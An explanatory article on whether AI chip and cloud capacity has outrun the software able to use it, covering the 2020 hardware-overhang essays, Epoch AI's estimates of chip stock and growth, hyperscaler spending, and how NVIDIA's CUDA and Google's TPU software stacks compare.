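# AI chip and cloud capacity compared with the software that uses it

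## What it means for AI hardware to run ahead of software

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, especially multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An AI chip does thousands of calculations at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor. Makers rate each chip by its peak speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers it could do in a second if all its arithmetic circuits stayed busy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks computing trends, puts the 2022 release price of NVIDIA's H100 at $34,000, and the largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

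Few organisations can buy on that scale, so many rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large clouds, which are data centres full of processors that customers rent over the internet. Customers pay for each hour they hold a chip, regardless of how well their programs run on it.

Developers need the chips for training and for inference. In training, a program feeds examples through a neural network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to reduce that error. This often takes weeks on thousands of chips. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer. Both depend on splitting the arithmetic into pieces that many circuits can do at the same time. According to cloud4scieng's *Accelerating Deep Learning Inference with Hardware and Software Parallelism* (2020), a technical blog report, splitting the work this way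 is harder for inference on a single input than for training.

The software stack sits between the model's code and the chip. A researcher describes a model in a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler translates that description into operations, libraries supply a kernel (a small, heavily tuned program) for each operation, and a driver passes the instructions to the chip. Each make of chip needs its own version of the lower layers, which somebody has to write.

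### The claim as forecasters made it in 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Some observers concluded that far more computing power was available than AI developers were using.

Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), estimated that the computing for GPT-3's training cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, and a similar amount on capital equipment. Jones argued that these budgets made a project 100 times larger plausible immediately, if executives would only stop thinking of language models as blue-sky research. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the world's computers and scientific budgets would have allowed somebody to make GPT-3 decades earlier, and that people now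 lacked the conviction to try.

Both writers called this situation a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before the software for them exists. The two essays do not quite fit this definition, because Jones and Gwern thought the basic method already existed and people had failed to notice what they could build with it. That method was to train the Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, at a larger scale.

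Jones's essay warns of a possible shortage of chips, not a surplus. Training GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, which Jones equated with about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly sales to data centres. At that rate, one project 100 times the size would absorb an entire quarter's sales, and Jones expected that several companies scaling up together could exhaust the supply. By January 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was predicting that growth in the computing power used for deep learning would soon slow, partly because training cost so much and partly because chips were scarce. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Jones asked whether the industry could afford one very large increase in computing power, while CSET asked whether it could sustain the same rate of growth for years.

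### Four gaps between hardware and its use

The phrase "software able to use it" can mean at least four things:

1. Compatibility: a program can run on the chip at all.
2. Efficiency: the program reaches a good share of the chip's peak speed.
3. Algorithms: methods exist that turn more computing power into better AI.
4. Demand: people want the output enough to pay for it.

A start-up's hardware could be years ahead of its software at a time when NVIDIA's was not, because code tuned for NVIDIA's chips won't run on a new design until somebody writes a compiler and kernels for it. *Deep Divides Between AI Chip Startups, Developers*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, describes projects that ran poorly or not at all on new devices, and chip makers who became vague about their software stack. In January 2020, the market analysts Counterpoint Research judged that NVIDIA would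 be tough to beat, particularly because of its software, and that many start-ups were avoiding direct competition with it by concentrating on inference. Nigel Toon, chief executive of the British chip maker Graphcore, called AI computing at least as much a software problem as a hardware one.

Software can also run ahead of hardware. Sankaralingam, Shavlik and Wright (2020) argued in *AI's Impact on Hardware* that chips needed a redesign to keep up with new kinds of neural network. All three worked for a chip company, SimpleMachines, and so had an interest in the conclusion, but a new network may indeed use operations that existing chips do slowly.

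Once a program runs, the usual measure of its efficiency is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the arithmetic a model strictly needs per second divided by the peak speed of the chips it occupies. If a training run performs 400 trillion of these necessary operations a second on a chip rated at 1,000 trillion, its MFU is 40%. The rest of the time, the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrive from memory or other chips, or they repeat work already done. Better kernels recover some of this loss, but not the part caused by memory and network links that are too slow for the arithmetic circuits, which is a shortcoming of the hardware. Peak FLOP/s is an incomplete guide to a chip's performance, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its work on the subject, includes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

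Estimates of training cost can depend heavily on whether chips reach their rated speed. Jones calculated two prices for a petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations a second kept up for a day. The first, about $1,000, used the chips and speeds behind the usual estimate of GPT-3's cost. The second, $25, assumed consumer graphics cards that cost a tenth as much each and ran their matrix circuits at the full rated speed, about four times as fast. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to the figure Gwern reproduces, so its training would have cost about $91,000 at the second price. Nobody trained such a model for close to that amount. Jones treated the $25 figure only as a lower bound, suspecting that there were other bottlenecks because otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

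A program may run efficiently and still have no good use for a larger machine. With many methods, results level off, and ten times the computing power barely improves them. This is the gap in algorithms. GPT-3 supported the view that Transformers could absorb more hardware, at least up to the size OpenAI had tested. Gwern pointed out that its prediction error had fallen about as far as the trend among smaller models implied, with no sign of leveling off. It was less clear that the trend would continue in larger models. Jones noted that the researchers who had measured it expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's total, whereas a project 100 times larger than GPT-3 would need 364,000. Jones suspected a misreading somewhere, or an effect of the short passages of text in the original analysis. If the trend had broken there, the methods of the day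 could not have made use of most of the supposed overhang.

The algorithms researchers develop can depend on the hardware they have, though forecasters often treat the two separately. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 forum post, projects better algorithms, larger budgets and faster hardware separately and multiplies the results. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) discusses the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds partly because it happens to suit the chips and system software that researchers already have. Its example is that developers may keep refining Transformers, for which chip makers now optimise, and neglect text diffusion models (a different way of generating text), which lack efficient hardware. If that is right, a chip may itself be part of the reason for a shortage of algorithms able to use it.

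Hardware can run ahead of what customers will pay for, even when the programs running on it are excellent. Jones thought that GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and estimated that a model 1,000 times larger would produce text at about $2 a page, still far below the cost of a human writer. But Jones also thought the money might not arrive, because if many companies trained similar models, competition could push the profit on each towards zero and so discourage the investment.

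The four gaps can open or close independently. For example, a start-up might have a chip with a very high peak speed but a compiler that fails on most popular models, so its chips go unsold while customers wait for NVIDIA's. The start-up's hardware is then ahead of its software when measured by compatibility, even though the industry as a whole has too little hardware to meet demand.

### From 1,000 delivered chips to the work of 288

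Suppose a cloud company takes delivery of 1,000 identical chips but has power for only 900. Its customers and its own teams hold 720 of those 900, an allocation rate of 80%. The programs on those 720 chips run at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40%, so the company's 1,000 chips do as much useful arithmetic as 288 chips would at peak speed (720 × 0.4 = 288).

| Stage | Chips, or equivalent at peak speed | Loss at this stage | Gap to which the loss belongs |
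|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1,000 | | |
| Powered | 900 | 100 | None of the four: missing electricity or buildings |
| Allocated to a job | 720 | 180 | Demand, or compatibility |
| Useful work at 40% MFU | 288 | 432 | Efficiency |

The 100 unpowered chips are a different kind of problem, since no compiler, algorithm or customer would bring them into use. Here the chips have run ahead of the power supply, which is also physical equipment. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, by Epoch AI's figure, so the company is short of about 100 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI describes the same case, in which expensive chips sit in warehouses because the grid cannot supply the power. Peddie, in *AI chip scarcity reshapes infrastructure strategy*, adds that chips also need cooling, network connections and skilled operators before anyone can use them. Someone who saw only the warehouse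 might conclude that the world had more hardware than it could use, even though customers might be waiting for every chip in it.

The 180 chips with power and no job are harder to explain, because the allocation rate alone does not show why they are free. The cause may be weak demand, if nobody wants more computing at the going price, or incompatibility, if customers are queuing for another make of chip because their programs will not run on this one. Even a very busy cloud leaves some chips unassigned, as spares for broken machines or between jobs, and these are little evidence of either problem.

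By far the largest loss, 432 chips' worth, comes from inefficiency. It is also the easiest to overlook, because all 720 allocated chips are switched on, drawing power and earning rent. The company can compare remedies by multiplying the rates at each stage. Connecting the last 100 chips, with the same allocation rate and MFU, would raise the result from 288 to 320. Finding jobs for every powered chip would raise it to 360, as would increasing MFU from 40% to 50% with the current allocation.

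The table does not include algorithms. The figure of 288 measures the amount of arithmetic, regardless of its purpose or whether the resulting model is worth anything. If a researcher finds a training method that produces an equally good model with half the operations, the company gets twice as much from its chips, but the figure stays at 288.

Most reports in 2026 describe a shortage of AI chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on building new computing capacity, and Epoch AI reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can buy. This is strong evidence against a general lack of demand, but the claim from 2020 could still be true in other senses. A company can be short of chips while getting 40% of the peak speed from those it has, and this inefficiency may worsen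 the shortage because the company needs more chips for the same work. It can also be short of NVIDIA's chips but have no use for a rival's, or buy every chip on the market to run methods that a better algorithm would make wasteful. Each sense of the claim therefore needs a different kind of evidence: which programs run on which chips, what MFU they reach, how much a model gains from more computing power, and what buyers pay.

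## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it has grown

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. A cloud company can fill in the "delivered" row of the table above by counting its own chips, but the worldwide total must be estimated. The main public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of sales and shipments since 2022. It covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and, in later versions, Cambricon, another Chinese maker.

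### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates how many chips NVIDIA sells from the revenue the company reports each quarter for data-centre computing products, nearly all of them hardware. This revenue came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price.

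In the quarter that ended in January 2025, NVIDIA earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200, in the form most customers bought, cost $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips. NVIDIA's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its days. Roughly 70% of this quarter fell in 2024, which gives about 210,000 chips for the last months of that year. Epoch AI's table lists 201,000, partly because it first subtracts a few percent of revenue for software and cloud services.

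The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's, measured in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (those stored in eight binary digits), which AI companies now use widely. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit speed. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 297,000 chips amount to roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, so one million of them amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The A100, which NVIDIA sold before the H100, counts as 0.32, and the H20, a heavily slowed version of the H100 for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15.

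Epoch AI uses different methods for the other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and does not disclose how many, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from TPUs and calculates a price per chip from the cost of parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, up 221% in a year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, but that figure includes sales to customers other than Google. Epoch AI relies mainly on a volume disclosed by Amazon for Trainium2 and on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei.

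### How far off the count could be

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its NVIDIA figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. These figures provide a partial check on the revenue method, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The closer match for Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy, because Epoch AI took Huang's figure into account when it chose its prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a bug fix in January 2026 pushed the Hopper estimate above the number NVIDIA had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its assumed prices, which brought the total back to about where it had been. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below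 NVIDIA's figure, and that gap is probably a better guide to the size of the error.

The estimates for other makers have changed more. The same *Changelog* records a 36% increase in the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs but only a 5% increase in the estimated number of chips, because Epoch AI now thinks Google switched to faster models sooner. In March 2026 it cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, which removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or under 4% of the world total at the end of 2025. NVIDIA's chips make up around two thirds of capacity, so a large error in the estimate for a smaller maker has little effect on the total.

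Epoch AI's estimates are also limited by their unit, the H100-equivalent, which measures theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI warns that one H100-equivalent of AMD chips may do more or less work than one of Google's or NVIDIA's, depending on the job, and that converting chips to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training. Its separate index for inference shows faster growth.

Epoch AI also counts chips when they are ready to install, which may be months before they do any work. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if each chip takes three months to go into service, and about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as "within weeks" by late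 that year. The full delay between sale and service may be longer, because NVIDIA may book the sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips. These delays matter because sales are growing so fast that the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all AI chips ever sold. Between 20% and 40% of the world's AI chips could be awaiting installation even if there were enough software and customers to use them all.

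Chip retirements affect the total much less. Epoch AI ignores them and thinks a typical NVIDIA chip lasts three to six years. Even if every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 had already been retired, the total at the end of 2025 would be only about 8% lower.

Epoch AI's figures leave out Cerebras, Graphcore, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch believes the makers it tracks account for the vast majority of capacity, so these omissions should have little effect on the world total. But the figures don't show how much hardware Cerebras and Graphcore built, or how much of it stood idle for lack of software.

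### The total and its rate of growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released with the database in January 2026, put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The later figure of 20 million H100-equivalents, for the end of 2025, is roughly the same as the number of physical chips, because Blackwell chips offset older and weaker ones and bring the average to about one H100 per chip.

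The growth rate is harder to state, because it depends heavily on the period. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. That means a doubling every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave a rate of 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, after roughly 6x in 2023. Both results can be right. The rows of the January data add up as follows, with the stock counted from early 2022:

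| Quarter | Additions (H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of quarter | Growth in additions since the row above, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | 0.12 million | |
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | 0.28 million | 1.6x |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 1.6 million | 5.9x |
| Q1 2024 | 925,000 | 2.5 million | Not comparable: AMD, Amazon and Huawei join the data |
| Q3 2025 | 3.9 million | 16.5 million | 2.6x |

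The 3.3x growth rate is an average over uneven years. Sales were nearly flat in 2022. NVIDIA's rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters, and the rest of that year's increase came from Google's TPUs entering the data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and NVIDIA began delivering the H100 in quantity, the amount of capacity added grew sixfold in a year. Since then, it has grown more steadily, by about 2.5x a year.

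Some of the 3.3x growth also reflects Epoch AI's wider coverage from 2024. AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied about 25% of the capacity added in the first quarter for which Epoch AI has data on them. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, additions rose about 55-fold with these companies included and 44-fold for NVIDIA and Google alone. The difference in yearly growth is small, at 3.4x with the three companies and 3.2x without them.

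Over three years, growth of 3.3x a year gives a 36-fold increase, while 2.5x a year gives about 16-fold. The lower rate is the safer starting point for projections from late 2026, because the higher one includes a surge that ended almost three years earlier. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence for this statistically significant. Any slowdown may simply reflect buyers being between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter ending in July 2026.

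All of these rates describe quarterly additions. The stock can grow at a different rate because it also includes everything sold earlier. At the end of 2025, the stock was about 20 million, of which about 13 million had been added that year. If additions grow 2.5x the next year, to about 32.5 million, the stock grows to about 52.5 million, or 2.6x. If additions stay at 13 million, the stock still grows by 65%. In 2025, by Epoch AI's later estimate, additions grew 2.7x and the stock tripled. The stock grew faster because so little of it dated from before the surge.

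The same arithmetic puts the stock at roughly 45 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, assuming quarterly additions kept growing 2.5x a year from 3.9 million a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, which would mean about 43 million if that figure refers to the stock.

### Testing a claim of 1,000-fold growth

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026), a newsletter essay, gives a far higher figure, a 1,000-fold increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022, a period Newman gives as 3.5 years. Newman attributes the speed to existing factories, which before ChatGPT already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly.

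That explanation is plausible, but the factor of 1,000 is far too high. At 3.3x a year, supply would grow about 65-fold in 3.5 years. At 4.1x, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would grow about 140-fold. A 1,000-fold increase in that time would require growth of more than sevenfold a year.

Much of the gap could come from starting the count at zero. Epoch AI's data begin with two months of A100 sales in early 2022, worth about 46,600 H100-equivalents, and leave out all earlier AI chips. By the third quarter of 2025, the running total was 355 times that first entry, while quarterly additions had grown only 55-fold. Starting from zero can therefore turn a rise of about 60-fold into one of more than 300-fold, but a further factor of about three remains unexplained. A slightly earlier starting point might account for it. With one month of sales instead of two, the first entry would be half as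 large and the ratio twice as high, so such a ratio is a poor measure of growth in the world's supply.

A 1,000-fold increase by the third quarter of 2025 would require the world's stock at the start of 2022 to have been about 16,500 H100-equivalents. That is 52,000 A100s, or about three weeks of NVIDIA's A100 sales at the time. NVIDIA had been shipping the A100 since June 2020, so the actual stock was probably much larger. Assuming it was 200,000 H100-equivalents, which equals eight or nine months of A100 sales at the early 2022 rate, the stock had grown about 100-fold by the end of 2025. If older chips brought the starting stock to 400,000, the increase was about 50-fold.

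### What the large clouds own and spend

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By location, around 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

NVIDIA does not publish its sales to each customer, but it tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest clouds, usually about half. In its *Methodology* for chip owners, Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of NVIDIA's revenue from 11% to about 13% because, at 11%, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to NVIDIA would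 have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was spending rapidly on AI.

| Company | Share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, 2025 | Other AI chips | Capital spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 21% | Some AMD | About $110 billion |
| Meta | About 13% | Some AMD | $72 billion |
| Google | About 9% | TPUs, most of its capacity | About $90 billion |
| Amazon | About 9% | Trainium and Inferentia | The highest of the five, partly for warehouses |
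| Oracle | 7–8% | | About $35 billion |

Google owned the most AI computing power at the end of 2025, with roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world total, even though it bought less than half as much from NVIDIA as Microsoft did. The January data include about 3.1 million H100-equivalents of TPUs sold by the start of November 2025. Meta, which relied mostly on NVIDIA, owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's position is less certain. It has 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 940,000 H100s, in addition to its NVIDIA chips.

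Google's lead is partly due to paying less for computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google paid about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for its TPU v6e, while NVIDIA's customers paid about $14,600 per H100-equivalent for the B200. NVIDIA's gross margin is around 75%, which Google avoids paying when it uses its own chips. The comparison understates the TPU's cost because it leaves out what Google spends on designing the chip. Still, the lower price helps explain how Google could spend only $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and end the year with more capacity than anyone else.

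Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing capacity. Based on the electrical power of the data centres OpenAI uses, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's capacity. The rest has other uses. Meta runs large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and smaller developers rent chips for language models, images, biology and robotics.

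By 2025 Google and Microsoft were each spending around five times the capital budgets that Jones had cited in 2020. The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It has recently grown by about 70% a year, and the companies have told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI expects all companies' AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, around 3% of American GDP. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers would spend more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

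A growing share of the money goes into very large single sites. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, led with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The lead passed to xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, then to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites. By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the site, and Anthropic rents part of it.

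A single large site makes it easier to train one very large model, but its capacity is a poor measure of total supply. Colossus 2 holds only about 3% of the estimated world stock. The capacity of the largest site may also grow more slowly from here. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would be a doubling time of about 11 months from Colossus 2. Another company could finish a larger site first, but a site of this size takes about two years to build, so work on it would probably have begun by now.

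### How much of the growth is money

Annual additions to computing capacity can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the peak performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation. If additions grew 2.5x a year, spending on chips must have grown about 1.7x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). That matches the 70% annual growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending, though the match may be partly luck because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and warehouses. Still, these figures suggest that larger budgets account for somewhat more than half of the growth in additions, measured on a logarithmic scale.

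Growth in AI computing capacity has come to depend less on higher spending and more on gains in capacity per dollar. According to Epoch AI's January data, spending on AI chips rose about 4.5x between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, while capacity per dollar rose only about 1.3x, so most of the 2023 surge came from higher spending. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending rose about 1.8x and capacity per dollar about 1.6x, because Blackwell was replacing the H100. These figures are approximate because the data use a single price for each type of chip across all quarters.

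The TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 gave Google about 2.5x the computing capacity of those shipped a year earlier, although the number of chips barely changed. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, compared with about 780,000 a year earlier, equivalent to 0.8 million. Epoch AI puts the price of a TPUv7 at about $11,700 and that of the older v6e at $4,100. At those prices, each H100-equivalent costs Google slightly more with the newer chip, so Google got the extra capacity by spending more.

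Computing on NVIDIA's chips has also become cheaper, even though the chips cost more. The H100 cost about six times as much as the company's leading AI chip of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Part of the gain came from using number formats with fewer bits, and Epoch AI thinks AI companies have already gained most of the benefit available from that method.

The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is an average: the figure hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Over a longer period, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, with budgets growing by 70% a year, the capacity added each year would grow about 2.2x annually instead of 2.5x.

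## How NVIDIA and Google built chips and software together

Google's lead in computing capacity depends on its TPUs, which outside developers long found hard to use, but NVIDIA's chips ran almost any neural network a developer was likely to write. Each company had designed its own chips and software to work together, as the example of a single matrix multiplication shows.

Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of inputs by a grid of weights (a neural network's parameters) of the same size takes about 137 billion operations, because each of the roughly 16.8 million numbers in the result requires 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions. In PyTorch or Google's framework JAX, a researcher writes this as one line, such as `y = x @ w`. That line doesn't specify how to divide the work or where to keep the data, so the software stack has to determine both.

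### The multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU

PyTorch checks which device holds the two matrices. If it is an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch passes the job to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines. cuBLAS contains many kernels for this operation and picks one to suit the shape of the matrices, the number format and the chip generation. NVIDIA's driver then queues the kernel on the GPU. These lower layers belong to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, which also includes a compiler and an extended version of C++ for writing new kernels.

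A GPU runs many threads in parallel, each a separate sequence of instructions. An H100 spreads them over 132 multiprocessors. A typical matrix multiplication kernel divides the output matrix into tiles, say 128 × 128, and assigns each tile to a block of threads on one multiprocessor. The threads copy strips of the two input matrices from the large memory beside the chip (HBM) into a small, fast memory inside the multiprocessor. They feed the strips to tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction, and write the finished tile back to HBM.

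A good kernel fetches the next strips while the tensor cores work on the current ones. It also needs a sensible tile size. This example has 1,024 tiles, so if each of the 132 multiprocessors takes one at a time, the job needs eight rounds, and 32 multiprocessors are idle in the last round. The amount of idle capacity depends on the tile size, which is one reason cuBLAS includes so many kernels.

A neural network usually applies a simple operation to the result straight away, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Running that step as a separate kernel means sending 16.8 million numbers to HBM and back. PyTorch's `torch.compile` command processes many operations together and merges such steps. For NVIDIA's GPUs, it usually writes the merged kernels in Triton, a language OpenAI developed for this purpose.

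### The multiplication on a Google TPU

A TPU does the same arithmetic in a few very large units. In Ironwood, the seventh generation, each unit is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, and every cell can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how data flow through the grid. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell, and holds it there. Inputs enter at one edge, partial sums pass from cell to cell without going to memory, and finished results leave at the other side. Engineers call this a systolic array. In the example, the weights make up 256 blocks, and a single grid would need about a million clock cycles to process them.

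JAX records the program's operations in a standard format called StableHLO. Google's compiler, XLA, then turns the whole program into instructions for the TPU. It merges operations, chooses how to lay out the data, and schedules transfers from memory and between chips. This planning matters more on a TPU than on a GPU, which can switch to other threads when data arrive late. The TPU's main processor runs a single thread, according to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), an account by Google's engineers. When XLA's code is too slow, programmers write kernels by hand in a language called Pallas.

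XLA plans everything in advance, so it compiles for particular matrix sizes. Language models constantly receive texts of different lengths, and the compiler may have to start again when the length changes. In April 2026 Basile and colleagues still listed this recompilation among the problems they were working on.

The size of the grid causes another loss. If a matrix is narrower than 256, XLA fills the gap with zeros, and the cells multiplying those zeros do no useful work. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses matrices 128 wide in its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Its attention arithmetic can therefore use at most half of Ironwood's grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a width of 64, which limits it to a quarter. NVIDIA's tensor cores work on small tiles, and Ibarra and colleagues find that an H100 or B200 therefore loses almost no performance at a width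 of 64. Researchers who develop on GPUs have had little reason to avoid such narrow matrices, which makes this a small example of the hardware lottery.

### Why NVIDIA's software came first and Google's stayed at home

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007, years before deep learning was a market. Some scientists already used graphics chips for calculation, but they had to write their calculations as drawing commands. CUDA let them write ordinary programs, for example to simulate molecules or process medical scans. Meanwhile, sales to video-game players paid for the chips.

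Deep learning researchers then adopted NVIDIA's existing chips and software. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, on two NVIDIA gaming cards with kernels they had written in CUDA. NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of neural-network kernels, in 2014. In 2017, a decade after releasing its general-purpose CUDA software, it added special-purpose circuits called tensor cores to its data-centre chips. PyTorch arrived in 2016, when NVIDIA's GPUs were already the standard hardware for AI research, and its developers designed many features around those GPUs, according to UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips*. NVIDIA's engineers have since spent years making PyTorch fast on their chips, as Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's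 help* reports.

Google started with its own workloads, so every TPU had a guaranteed customer. Its first TPUs were running in its data centres by 2015, serving products such as Search. When a new TPU needed different code, Google could assign its own engineers to write it, without having to persuade outsiders to learn an unfamiliar chip. But this also left Google with software that few others used, as its developers settled on JAX and XLA while most others settled on PyTorch.

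Both chip lines advanced quickly. The table gives the makers' published specifications, with peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Launch | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 624 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVIDIA B200 (in GB200 servers) | 2024 | 5,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s |
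| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 918 | 95 GB | 2.8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 1,836 | 32 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 4,614 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |

From the A100 to Rubin, peak speed rose 28-fold but memory bandwidth only 11-fold. Kernels therefore have to reuse each number they load more often to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, which makes them harder to write. Google's Ironwood and NVIDIA's B200 have similar specifications, so comparing them largely tests software and price.

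Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. A message between the two most distant chips in a group of about 1,000 crosses roughly 7 links instead of 16. Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in its third quarter of 2026. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the chip matches or exceeds Rubin's performance, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but his company sells the chip.

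### Opening the TPU to outsiders

Google first rented TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. Synced's *PyTorch / XLA Library Reaches General Availability on Google Cloud* (2020) reports that customers could use the chips only through Keras and TensorFlow, Google's older framework, and that this frustrated developers who worked in PyTorch. Engineers from Google, Facebook and Salesforce began building PyTorch/XLA in 2019 to run PyTorch on TPUs, and released it for general use the next year.

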